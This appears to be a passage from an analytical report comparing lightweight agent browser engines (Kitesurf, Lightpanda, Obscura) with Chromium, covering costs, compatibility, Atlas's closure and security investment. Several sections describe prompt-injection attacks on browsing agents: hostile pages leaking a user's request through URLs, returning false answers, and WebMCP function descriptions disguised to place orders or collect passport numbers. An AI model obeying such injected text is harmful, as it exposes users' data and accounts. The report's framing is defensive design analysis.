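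Cloudflare took twelve weeks to build Kitesurf, from the first code in May to the launch. Its engineers first asked an AI agent to convert Obscura, an existing headless engine, to run on Workers. The result was poor until they gave the agent a detailed plan and a clear definition of success. After that, people chose the architecture, while agents worked through selected parts of the Web Platform Tests. The team also ran the same tasks on real websites in both Kitesurf and Chromium and compared the images at every step. Chromium is probably a better guide to how websites behave than the standards alone.

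When something fails, Kitesurf shows a blank frame or leaves an element out so that the session can continue. This design rule deserves more caution than Cloudflare gives it. A person would usually notice the gap, but an agent that extracts text may not know that a row of prices or a warning is missing, and will then answer as if the page were complete. Flavio Copes recommends checking each result, for example by confirming that it has the required fields, and repeating the task in Chromium if the check fails.

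### How much does it save?

Cloudflare compared the two engines on 14 web pages and reported the median of five runs. "HTML extraction" means loading a page and returning its code.

| Measure | Kitesurf | Chromium | Kitesurf compared with Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time, screenshot | 380 ms | 1,173 ms | 3.1 times less |
| Processor time, HTML extraction | 229 ms | 877 ms | 3.8 times less |
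| Memory, screenshot | 57.8 MiB | 271.0 MiB | 4.7 times less |
| Memory, HTML extraction | 39.4 MiB | 273.7 MiB | 7.0 times less |
| Total time, screenshot | 1,148 ms | 637 ms | 1.8 times slower |
| Total time, HTML extraction | 820 ms | 472 ms | 1.7 times slower |

Chromium had an advantage in the last two rows because it was already running and had compiled the pages' scripts on an earlier visit. Kitesurf also draws pages without a graphics processor, and Martinho and colleagues attribute most of the delay to drawing and compressing images.

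For short jobs, the memory figures overstate the saving. A server has to hold a session's memory until the session ends, so the number of jobs it can handle depends on memory multiplied by time. For a screenshot, Chromium used 271.0 MiB for 0.637 seconds, or about 173 MiB-seconds, and Kitesurf used 57.8 MiB for 1.148 seconds, or about 66. The saving is therefore 2.6 times, compared with 4.7 times for memory alone. For HTML extraction it drops from 7.0 times to 4.0. In a longer session, where the browser spends most of its time waiting for the model, both engines hold their memory for about as long, so the saving should be closer to the figures in the table. Even those figures are below the tenfold gain that Lightpanda's founders wanted before they would start.

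Customers may not receive the saving. According to Cloudflare's documentation, memory and processor time drive a customer's bill, but Nugraha (2026) points out in *Cloudflare Kitesurf* that Browser Run charges for browser hours, at $0.09 an hour beyond a free allowance, and for the number of browsers open at once. Kitesurf is free while in beta. If Cloudflare later charged the same hourly rate for it, a million screenshots would cost about $29 on Kitesurf and $16 on Chromium, because Kitesurf takes longer. Cloudflare would save on servers and could pass that on through a lower rate, but it has not published one.

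### What Kitesurf cannot do

At launch, Kitesurf passed over 215,000 of the individual checks in the Web Platform Tests, and Cloudflare's documentation now puts the figure at over 235,000. Chromium passes far more, about 2.2 million according to *Lightpanda 1.0* (2026), a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru.

| Engine | Checks passed | Share of Chromium's count |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | About 2.2 million (October 2026) | 100% |
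| Ladybird | 2.09 million (August 2026) | 95% |
| Lightpanda | 1.7 million (October 2026) | 77% |
| Kitesurf | 235,000 (November 2026) | 11% |

The suite has slightly more checks than Chromium passes, since no engine passes them all. If Chrome still passes about 97%, as it reportedly did a year ago, the suite has about 2.3 million checks, and Kitesurf passes roughly a tenth of them. Kitesurf gained about 20,000 in a little over three months. Ladybird, which has far fewer easy gains left, added 13,690 in January alone.

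Cloudflare also publishes much higher percentages for particular areas, including 96% for HTML and 97% for the DOM, the tree of page elements that scripts read and change. It doesn't give the number of checks behind each percentage, and it gives no figure for CSS, which controls how pages look. Copes warns that 97% in one area does not mean 97% of websites will work, because a real site combines thousands of behaviours and fails if a single important one is missing. Kitesurf does correctly display Wikipedia, Hacker News and much of Cloudflare's customer dashboard.

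Cloudflare tells customers to use Chromium if they need any of the following:

- video or 3D graphics
- a site whose bot check examines the technical details of the browser's encrypted connection, which differ between real browsers and imitations
- a long signed-in session in which the browser has to remember its state

The last of these rules out most of what people want an agentic browser for, such as answering mail or updating a work calendar. Kitesurf could be given this ability later, but it would then have to keep the cookies and stored data that its disposable design avoids.

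The bot checks matter even for public pages. InfoQ (2026) reported that Hacker News users asked whether Cloudflare, which also sells bot protection to websites, would let its own browsers through. Kitesurf cannot complete such checks, which at least partly answers the question. Better rendering would not necessarily help. In *Lightpanda Browser Tutorial*, Minialga (2026) tested nine pages that try to block bots. Chrome loaded seven when it identified itself as a desktop browser, but three in its default headless mode. Lightpanda loaded five, and simple programs that fetch a page without running a browser loaded six. The sample is small, and Minialga's employer sells services for getting past such blocks, but the results suggest that sites respond more to how a visitor identifies itself than to how well its engine works.

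Cloudflare launched Kitesurf on August 6, according to its *Introducing Kitesurf, an agent-first browser on Browser Run* (2026). Linuxiac's *Cloudflare Open-Sources Kitesurf, Its Lightweight Browser Engine for AI Agents* reports that Cloudflare improved the browser's compatibility in September. On November 13 Cloudflare published the source code under a licence that lets anyone change and reuse it. Customers can now run a copy in their own Cloudflare account, but Copes found that this copy has no login. Unless the owner adds one, anyone who guesses the copy's address can browse the web through it in the owner's name and at the owner's expense.

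### Lightpanda, Obscura and the cost of thinking

Lightpanda is a more mature example. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a young programming language, and released version 1.0 in October after two years of work. It uses V8 to run scripts but doesn't draw pages. Seguin (2026) explains in *What does Lightpanda see?* that it still has to estimate where each element would be, because some pages load more content only when the visitor nears the bottom, and automation tools click on an element by aiming at its coordinates. Lightpanda used a very crude estimate until November, when version 1.0.5 began to calculate positions from the sizes of elements.

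Lightpanda's *Benchmarks* reports a test in which Lightpanda and Chrome followed every link on a 933-page demonstration site. With 25 tasks running in parallel, Lightpanda took 4.81 seconds and 123 MB of memory, while Chrome took 46.70 seconds and 2.0 GB. With a single task, Lightpanda was only 1.6 times as fast as Chrome, although it still used far less memory. Lightpanda's developers chose the site and ran the test. In Minialga's test on a Nike product listing, eight Lightpanda processes used about 600 MB, against 1.9 GB for Chrome, but the true gap is smaller because the Chrome figure counts some shared memory twice. Lightpanda's advantage appears to depend heavily on the pages and on how many run at once.

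Lightpanda also tested whether a lighter engine makes an agent worse at its job. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 33 questions from the AssistantBench benchmark and 53 from GAIA. Using the same browser tools, agent-browser, Claude scored 57.6% on AssistantBench with either Chromium or Lightpanda. On GAIA it scored 84.9% with Chromium and 81.1% with Lightpanda, a difference of two questions. Lightpanda missed some content that a rendered page would have shown.

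Changing the tools had a larger effect. With Lightpanda's own tools, the score on AssistantBench rose to 66.7%, while the browser-use tools scored 39.4% with Chromium. Lightpanda sells an engine, but its developers concluded that the tools matter more. The results support the claim that agents don't need exact rendering, at least for looking things up. They also mean that a company whose agent does badly on Chromium should work on its tools before replacing the engine.

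The same experiment allows a rough estimate of how much money an engine can save. With Lightpanda's built-in agent, the model's tokens cost $1.94 per question on AssistantBench and $0.34 on GAIA. No question reached the 30-minute time limit, and half an hour of a rented browser costs 4.5 cents at Cloudflare's rate. The browser would therefore have added at most about 2% to the cost of an AssistantBench question and 13% to that of a GAIA question. A cheaper browser saves little for an agent that uses a model on every page. The saving matters much more to someone who collects a million pages with a fixed script and rarely or never uses a model.

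Obscura, the project that inspired Kitesurf, is a headless engine written in Rust. oracore.dev's *Obscura* lists its advertised figures as 30 MB of memory and 85 milliseconds to load a page, along with a "stealth mode". Such modes usually try to hide that a program is doing the browsing. Lightpanda, by contrast, identifies itself by default and doesn't let users borrow another browser's name. It also supports Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets an agent prove cryptographically who operates it. A website that wants to admit honest agents has more use for that proof than for a faster engine. Lightpanda ranks first in its own comparison of these engines, which also includes one called Moli.

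Both Cloudflare and Lightpanda still offer Chromium on their hosted services for pages that their own engines can't handle.

### What a disposable browser protects

A browser created for one task has no signed-in sessions, saved passwords or history unless someone supplies them. If a prompt injection tells the agent to open the user's mail, the agent gets a login page. An agent confined to an empty browser on a server could not reach any of the accounts and files that Zenity's hijacked agents reached. Tachoire and Hallett make this case for Lightpanda in *Browser security in the age of AI agents*, warning that a model with direct access to a person's own browser can see and do whatever that person can.

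Their argument is sound, but it doesn't favour any engine. Browser Run can start a fresh Chromium for each task, and any company can do the same by running Chromium in a container, a closed-off environment that it deletes afterwards. A light engine reduces the overhead of starting a fresh browser, so developers have less reason to reuse one. Browser Run now lets several programs connect to one session to avoid that overhead, and Cloudflare tells developers to create a separate context for each program so that their cookies don't mix. A developer who forgets to do so loses much of the benefit of a disposable session.

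An empty browser doesn't prevent all harm. If the user's request mentions an illness or an unannounced merger, a hostile page can get the agent to leak this information by opening a web address that contains it. A page can also make the agent return a false answer. An empty browser also doesn't restrict the agent's other tools. A model might read the web in a disposable browser and send mail through a separate connection. An injection stays in the model's interaction history after the browser is gone, and may still lead it to send a message. A two-model design like CaMeL's would guard against this.

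Cloudflare's customers can also list the host names that a Browser Run session may contact. This works well for collecting data from a known site. However, one of Cloudflare's examples allows every subdomain of `example.com`, which could allow Trail of Bits' trick with made-up subdomains, so developers should list exact names where possible.

A developer can add an account to a disposable browser without adding all of the user's accounts. Browser Run offers two ways. In the first, the agent pauses at a login page, a person signs in through a live view of the session, and the agent continues. In the second, the developer routes requests for a chosen site through a separate program that adds the login details, so the browser never holds them. An attacker who hijacks the agent then can't copy the details, but can still misuse them while the session lasts, because the program adds them to every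 request the agent makes to that site. The service therefore has to check what each request is for, as Hossen's test server did.

### Is a young engine easier to break into?

An attacker can also target the engine itself, and the makers of agent browsers have shown less progress there. Kitesurf, Lightpanda, Obscura and Moli all run scripts on V8. V8 flaws are a common way into Chrome, so these browsers depend on Google's fixes and have their own patch gap. They do have a smaller attack surface, because they leave out most of Blink.

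The damage a successful attack can do depends on the engine. In Kitesurf, most of the code that reads and draws pages is Rust compiled to WebAssembly, which can only write to its own block of memory, so a bug in an image decoder should do little damage beyond the page. A bug in V8 is more serious, because V8 enforces the boundaries between isolates. Chromium guards against Spectre attacks by giving each page its own process, which Kitesurf does not do. Kitesurf therefore relies on whatever further barriers Cloudflare has put around the isolates. On a shared service, a failure of those barriers could expose other customers' sessions, whereas an attack on one person's browser usually harms only that person.

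Lightpanda gives each session a separate process when it runs many at once, which is a better starting point. But it is written in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, without Rust's checks. Lightpanda chose Zig for speed and simplicity, and as a safer option than C. Lightpanda began enforcing CORS by default only with version 1.0. Before that, unless the operator had turned enforcement on, a script on one site might have been able to read responses that another site meant to keep from it. Such a script could read the user's mail if the browser were signed in, though it would find little to read in a browser with no accounts.

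The same weakness in a browser engine can be acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another. If an operator runs a new engine in a short-lived, locked-down container with no passwords or access to internal systems, an attacker who breaks the engine gains only limited access. The operator is then relying more on the container, which many people have tested, than on the engine. On a user's laptop, with the user's cookies, the same engine would need all the protections that Chromium's developers have spent years building.

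### Changing the website instead

Clicking through websites is hard for agents because the sites were designed for people to look at. WebMCP, which began with Google's Chrome team, lets a site offer functions that an agent can call. A travel site might offer one function to search for flights and another to book a ticket, each with fixed inputs such as a date and a destination. The agent no longer has to take a screenshot, guess which box is the date field, type into it and check the result. The functions run in the page, so they can use a signed-in user's session.

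WebMCP is still a draft by a community group, and its details are changing. Browser Run supports it in Kitesurf and in experimental "Lab" sessions of Chrome, and has already had to change versions of the interface once. The tool that lets agents call the functions through Chrome's developer interface requires an experimental setting. Sites also have to write the functions, and few have a reason to do so until many agents can use them. To address this, Cloudflare has released a developer preview that it promises will give any website a WebMCP interface with one switch.

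Defined functions could make some protections easier to build. When an agent calls a booking function, the browser can identify which site offered the function and exactly what data the agent is passing to it, whereas it can only infer what clicking a button marked "Continue" will do. A system like SOPGuard could check the origin of each input before the call goes through. An agent that only called functions would also avoid most of the page's text, including many comments from strangers, though a function that returns product reviews would still expose it to such comments.

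WebMCP also leaves several problems unsolved. The site writes the name and description of each function, and the model reads them, so they can carry a prompt injection. A hostile site can describe a function as a price search when it really places an order. It can also make a passport number a required input, and an agent that has just read the user's mail might supply it. The high leak rates that Wang and colleagues measured on forms suggest that agents readily fill in whatever a task seems to require. Some functions ask the user for confirmation, but a malicious site has no reason to include that step. If an advertising script can add a function to a shop's page, the browser needs to know that the shop did not write it, as it does with buttons.

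None of this needs a new engine, but browsers need to treat a function's description as untrusted text and decide for themselves when to ask the user.

### Which browser for which task?

The choice depends mainly on whether the agent needs an account, and shopping is the hardest case because the agent needs one only at the end. It can compare products in a disposable browser, which contains no user data that a malicious review page could steal. It can then pass the chosen product's name and price to a second browser that is signed in to one shop. The second browser still has to read the shop's pages, including text written by sellers, so the user should confirm the item, price and delivery address before paying. Using two browsers is somewhat less convenient because the comparison won't show prices and discounts that depend on the user's account.

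| Task | Browser that suits it | Accounts available to the agent | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | Disposable browser on a server; a light engine if it handles the site, otherwise Chromium | None | Give a false answer or leak the user's request |
| Mass extraction | Light engine, limited to named sites, with checks on the results and Chromium for pages that fail | None | Return false data or waste computing time |
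| Shopping | Disposable browser for comparing; up-to-date Chromium for paying | One shop, at the end | Order the wrong item or change the delivery address, if the user confirms without looking |
| Work in signed-in accounts | Up-to-date Chromium-based browser that limits which sites the agent may read and act on | Those the task needs | Misuse any account within those limits |

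## Where should AI companies put their effort?

OpenAI tried to handle most of these tasks in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, but shut it down after less than ten months and now relies partly on an extension for other companies' browsers. Atlas used Chromium's engine, so its closure is weak evidence about whether a new engine is worth building, but it suggests that a browser takes a lot of work even with an existing engine.

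### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas on October 21, 2025, for Macs only, with Windows, iOS and Android versions "coming soon", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. At launch, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use saved passwords, and users could run it signed out of their accounts, according to the release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*. These were some sensible limits, but a signed-in agent could still carry data from one site to another, and the attacks that researchers later tried on Atlas needed little more than that.

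The Atlas release notes list 17 updates in the 20 weeks after launch, and only five mention the agent. Much of the rest is ordinary browser work. Atlas got tab groups, which Chrome had offered for years, in January 2026. Other updates fixed problems with typing in Korean and Japanese and with a bookmark bar that could turn into a white strip in full-screen mode. No entry gives a Chromium version or mentions a security fix, so users could not tell from the notes how far Atlas was behind Chrome. The longest gap between entries was four weeks, over the New Year. The listed updates average less than one a week, though OpenAI may have shipped builds it didn't list. Google has since begun a trial of two security releases a week.

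In March 2026, OpenAI announced plans to merge its Atlas browser, ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex into one new desktop app, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. In July, the newest entry in Atlas's release notes was still dated March 10, perhaps because the team had moved on to the new app. On July 9, OpenAI's James Sun announced the end of Atlas alongside ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Atlas stopped working a month later, and OpenAI never released the Windows and phone versions.

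According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), Sun explained on X that persuading people to change browsers had turned out to be much harder than adding features to the browser they already used. Sun also said that building a whole browser didn't play to OpenAI's strengths, which are its models and agents. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) calls the closure a change of strategy and argues that OpenAI had come to see the browser as a feature of a larger product.

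Nobody at OpenAI seems to have named security as a reason for closing Atlas. OpenAI's closure notice mentions that browsers "require ongoing security maintenance", but only to explain why people should not keep using a discontinued one. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026) recalls that vulnerabilities "plagued" Atlas but does not claim that they led to its closure. The cost of security work may have contributed to the decision, since it makes a browser more expensive for a company that would rather build models, but that is a guess.

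The Browser Company gave security as a reason for closing Arc, its Chromium-based browser. Arc will stop working on December 22, 2026, so that the company's engineers can concentrate on Dia, a newer AI browser. Clubic's *C'est officiel, Arc Browser a une date de fin et elle approche* (2026) quotes the company as saying that keeping a browser secure takes constant, dedicated work, and more of it in the age of AI. Atlassian had bought The Browser Company for $610 million in September 2025, with a promise to keep maintaining Arc. If a company with Atlassian's backing chooses not to maintain two Chromium-based browsers, a small start-up should think hard before shipping one.

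OpenAI replaced Atlas with three ways of browsing. The first is a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app for Mac and Windows, which keeps its cookies and logins separate from Chrome's, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The second is a cloud browser on OpenAI's servers, which can keep working after the user closes the laptop. The third is the extension, which works in the user's own signed-in browser. Since an upgrade in October, the extension has been able to read across open tabs and, in Work mode, control them. International Business Times reports that its listing in Google's extension store shows about 7 million users and that it also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera, whereas Atlas ran only on Macs.

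Moving to an extension helped security in one way and hurt it in another. OpenAI no longer has to deliver Google's engine fixes to those users, because the maker of their browser does. But the agent now works in the browser where people keep their mail and bank logins, and a hostile page can still try the same injections on it.

### What the other companies are doing

Anthropic has arrived at nearly the same arrangement without shipping a separate browser. Besides Claude in Chrome, it now offers a browser panel inside its desktop app, and new users without the extension get the panel by default. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* says the panel runs the same safeguards as the extension and doesn't touch the user's own tabs.

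The panel offers to import cookies from the user's main browser so that Claude is signed in to the same sites. It helpfully labels banking and email sites and lists them first, but it preselects every site. This is a poor default because Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts or medical information. A user who clicks through the import gives Claude the sessions for any such sites on the list, and they stay available in later tasks on that computer. Anthropic could easily leave the sensitive sites unselected.

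| Company | How its AI gets a browser | Who delivers the engine's fixes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extension, browser in its desktop app, cloud browser | The user's browser maker for the extension, OpenAI for the others | Extension on every plan; cloud browser on paid plans except Go |
| Anthropic | Extension, browser in its desktop app | Google for the extension, Anthropic for the app | Paid plans |
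| Google | Built into Chrome | Google | Paying subscribers in the United States and India |
| Microsoft | Built into Edge | Microsoft, using Google's code | Paying subscribers in the United States; still experimental |
| Perplexity | Its own browser, Comet | Perplexity, using Google's code | Available; browser control uses paid credits |
| Atlassian | Its own browser, Dia | The Browser Company, using Google's code | Available on Mac and Windows; AI features optional |

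OpenAI's agent may now be available to more Chrome users than Google's own. Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features* reports that OpenAI's upgraded extension works with all ChatGPT plans, while Google limits auto browse by country, language and subscription. Microsoft is cautious too, advising people to watch Browse with Copilot while it works, according to Exame's *IA no navegador* (2026).

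Perplexity is the AI company still committed to a browser of its own. *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that it updated Comet for Apple's folding iPhone in October. Perplexity also faces the lawsuit over browsing data, which Infobae's *Demandan a Perplexity* (2026) describes. According to the complaint, the company installs and automatically updates at least three extensions that send it the full address of every page, even when the assistant is closed and the user has switched off access to the browsing history. An address can contain the name of a medicine that someone searched for. The two plaintiffs blame the extensions and say that Chromium itself sends no such copies. No court has tested these claims yet, but if they are true, a better engine would have made no difference to the plaintiffs.

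Dia, like Comet, is a Chromium-based browser designed around an assistant. Playtech's *Browserul care bate Google Chrome la propriul joc* lists a free version without AI and paid versions from $10 a month.

Some browser makers have decided to wait before adding agents. In November 2025, the search company Kagi released version 1.0 of Orion, a browser that uses Apple's WebKit engine. Kagi said it was not against AI but did not want to rush insecure, always-on agents into the core of a browser. Orion's users lose some convenience but avoid attacks that depend on an agent having access to their logged-in sessions.

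### Five things to pay for

An AI company with money for browser security could spend it on a new engine, on keeping a Chromium-based browser up to date, on access rules for agents, on making its model resist prompt injections, or on isolated browsers in the cloud.

| Investment | Attacks it addresses | Cost of keeping it up | Who already pays | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New engine | Exploits written for Blink and V8; many memory bugs, if the code is in Rust | Engine, security and compatibility teams for as long as the product lives | Donors to Ladybird and Servo; Cloudflare and Lightpanda for light engines | Everyone, if the code is open and websites work in it |
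| Fast-updating Chromium-based browser | Exploits for bugs that Google has already fixed | Merging, testing and shipping, soon perhaps twice a week | Google writes most fixes; each browser maker merges them | Only the maker's own users |
| Access rules for agents | Theft and misuse of accounts after an injection has worked | A modest amount of code, and steady work on false alarms | Google for Chrome; a few research groups | Every Chromium-based browser, if Google accepts the code |
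| Model robustness | Injections in web pages, mail and files | New attacks and new training for every model | Each laboratory, for its own models | That laboratory's customers |
| Isolated cloud browsers | Access to the files and sessions on a user's computer, through an injection or an engine exploit | Servers, container updates, sites that block agents | Cloudflare, OpenAI and other hosts | Mostly the host's customers |

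The main reason to put a new engine last is that attackers have a much cheaper option than exploiting browser bugs. Google has offered up to $250,000 for a chain of bugs that escapes Chrome's sandbox. Posting a comment with hidden instructions costs nothing, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, Comet and Atlas leaked data in about two-thirds of runs. An attacker who wants a user's email will use hidden instructions as long as they work, even if a new engine makes escaping the sandbox more expensive.

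The argument only works for a company that keeps its engine up to date. If a browser is months behind Chrome, attackers can easily get in through the engine too. Anyone who ships a browser therefore has to fund updates before anything else on the list. That includes OpenAI and Anthropic, whose desktop apps now include browsers. These apps may look less like browsers than Atlas did, but they open the same hostile pages.

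Updating promptly might cost roughly $2 million a year. Fast Feed's *The Browser Company explains why it stopped developing Arc*, a summary of a 2025 news report, says that the company's security engineering team grew from one person to five. The estimate assumes that each engineer costs $400,000 a year with overheads. Atlassian can afford that, but it is a lot for a start-up, and the five engineers would also have to look after the company's own code. AI can do more of the merging and testing than it could in 2025, but a person still has to decide what to do when a critical fix breaks the product.

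Access rules look like the best use of additional spending. They limit the damage when an injection succeeds, they need no change to Blink or V8, and the published designs are ready to copy. Companies may be neglecting these rules because their benefit is hard to show. An agent that stops to ask permission looks clumsier in a demonstration than one that carries on, and customers don't see the thefts that the rules prevent.

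The access rules rely on the engine's containment. If a browser keeps the list of permitted sites in its browser process, an attacker who can escape from a renderer can change the list. A company that wrote its own engine would have to get Site Isolation and the sandbox right before its access rules gave much protection against that attacker, whereas Chromium already includes both.

Training the model is the only one of the five that protects the agent outside the browser, for instance when it reads a PDF or works in a code repository. Only a model laboratory can do this, but other companies can choose a model by how well it resists attacks, and the measured differences between models matter more than most engineering work on the agent layer. Because the benefit of training mostly stays within one laboratory's models, laboratories could share more of the attacks they collect, as some already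 do through the benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes. Sharing attacks might help a company's rivals, but it could also protect its own reputation, because users blame all agents when one of them empties a mailbox.

Isolated browsers protect against both routes until the user signs in. At Cloudflare's price of $0.09 an hour, an agent that browses for an hour every day costs only $2.70 a month. A bigger drawback than price is that some websites block these browsers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns that a site that works normally in the user's own browser may still block the cloud browser.

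The same page shows how an isolated browser can gradually become like an ordinary one. When the agent reaches a login page, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user types the password into a form that the agent's model cannot see. This is a good design, but the login persists for later tasks until it expires, so after a few months the cloud browser may hold sessions for the user's mail, accounting software and electricity supplier at once. ChatGPT asks before opening a site it has not used, and it is meant to ask before payments and other steps that are hard to undo, but a hijacked agent could still read a lot of the user's data. OpenAI lets users clear the data for a single site, and it would be safer to do that automatically at the end of a task, with an option to stay signed in.

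Remote browsing also sends data to the company that runs the browser. Privacy Guides points out that OpenAI will probably have direct access to whatever happens inside its cloud browser. Someone researching a medical condition might reasonably prefer a local browser with no agent in it.

### Is it a problem that Google runs Chromium?

Google's engineers make the great majority of changes to Chromium, and Google decides its direction. Another company can reject a change in its own copy, but must then maintain the difference in every later release. For example, Google phased out, despite objections, the older extension interface that the most powerful ad blockers relied on, and makers of other Chromium-based browsers had to follow or keep the old code working themselves.

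AI companies have more to fear from Google than the makers of ad blockers did, because Gemini competes with their agents. Google could give Gemini abilities in Chrome that no extension may have. It has already done this to some extent. Gemini's panel could take screenshots and read local files, which is why Unit 42's attack on it was so serious. Google could also tighten the rules of its extension store, through which OpenAI reaches those 7 million people. OpenAI became more dependent on Google when it gave up Atlas, though it can fall back on the browser in its desktop app.

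A company that built a new engine would no longer depend on Google's code, but Google would still influence the web because site owners test their pages in Chrome. That is why Microsoft, with far more users than any AI start-up, gave up its EdgeHTML engine. A company gets more influence for its money by employing engineers to work on Chromium itself. They can argue about a design before Google settles it, and Google then helps to maintain what they contribute. In January 2025 the Linux Foundation set up a fund for such work, called Supporters of Chromium-Based Browsers, with backing from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Opera. Paying into the fund doesn't give a company a veto over Google's decisions, so the company would still depend on Google, though less than before.

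A second worry is that one exploit threatens every browser that shares the engine. Here it helps to separate the risk to each user from the risk to everyone. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance in a given year of a flaw that attackers exploit widely. If all browsers share one engine, each user has a 10% chance of exposure, and there is a 10% chance that everybody is exposed. If half of the users move to an independent engine that is just as safe, each user's chance is still 10%, but the chance that both groups are exposed in the same year falls to 10% × 10%, or 1%. (The figures are invented, and a young engine would probably be less safe than the old one.)

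So a company that pays for a second engine doesn't make its own users safer, but society benefits from having a working browser left when the other engine is in trouble. This is a good reason for many companies to fund an engine together, but a poor one for a single start-up to write its own. The amounts can be small by AI standards. The $2 million a year assumed above for five security engineers is about 70 times the sponsorships that Ladybird listed in its newsletter for June. The same money would also help Servo a great deal, and other engines can borrow Servo's Rust code.

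A company that needs independence from Google this year could build on Mozilla's Gecko or Apple's WebKit, old, tested engines that Google does not control. The argument over Chromium and new engines tends to leave them out. Geo News' *Arc Browser is shutting down* (2026) mentions Zen, a browser based on Gecko, as the usual suggestion for people leaving Arc. A company that builds on Gecko still has to manage a patch gap, the delay between Mozilla's security fixes and its own.

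The most practical argument for controlling more of the browser is access to its internals. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, "site tools" (functions that a web page offers for an agent to call) work in the app's built-in browser but not in Chrome. An extension also can't reliably record which script added a button to a page. A company can overcome these limits by modifying Chromium, without building a new engine.

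Shared standards such as WebMCP would help the companies that want to stay with extensions. Another standard could cover permissions. Chrome already lets users restrict an extension to particular sites, and the browser enforces the restriction. The standard could let an extension narrow its access further for each task, for example to read a recipe site and type only into a grocer's site, with the browser process holding the list. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents would then get much of the protection that Google gave its own agent. Google has little commercial reason to build this, but Microsoft or Brave could add it first and offer the code to Chromium.

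### How the answer depends on the company

A browser maker such as Google, Microsoft or Atlassian already pays for an engine and its updates, so it should next spend money on access rules that the browser process enforces on both the maker's own agent and other companies' agents. This may be easiest for Atlassian because its browser, Dia, is for office work. An employer can list the few sites an agent needs, and strict rules interrupt people less when the list is short. A smaller maker that can't ship Google's fixes within a day or two should speed up its updates before adding an agent.

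An AI lab should first make its models more robust, because nobody else can train them. It should then work on the checks around the model and better defaults for the sessions its agent can use. An extension and a cloud browser cover most of what its customers want to do. OpenAI's experience with Atlas suggests that a full browser takes a lot of engineering time for features unrelated to AI, such as tab groups. The case for trying to build one again would be stronger if Google restricted extensions.

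A light engine makes most sense for cloud providers. Cloudflare benefits directly from the memory and processor time that Kitesurf saves, and most of the sessions Kitesurf replaces aren't logged in to any account. Because many customers share its machines, Cloudflare should spend its security budget mainly on isolating customers' sessions from one another, which includes updating V8 promptly.

A start-up should normally write an extension or rent isolated browsers, choose a model with good published results against injections, and copy an existing access-rule design. If its idea needs a change inside Blink or V8, it can keep the change small and offer it to the Chromium project. Forking Chromium is reasonable only if the company can name the person who will ship the next critical fix and a backup for when that person is away. Start-ups like Lightpanda are an exception because the engine is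 their product, and customers who collect millions of public pages have a clear reason to pay for it. These start-ups still have to persuade customers not to enter their passwords in it.
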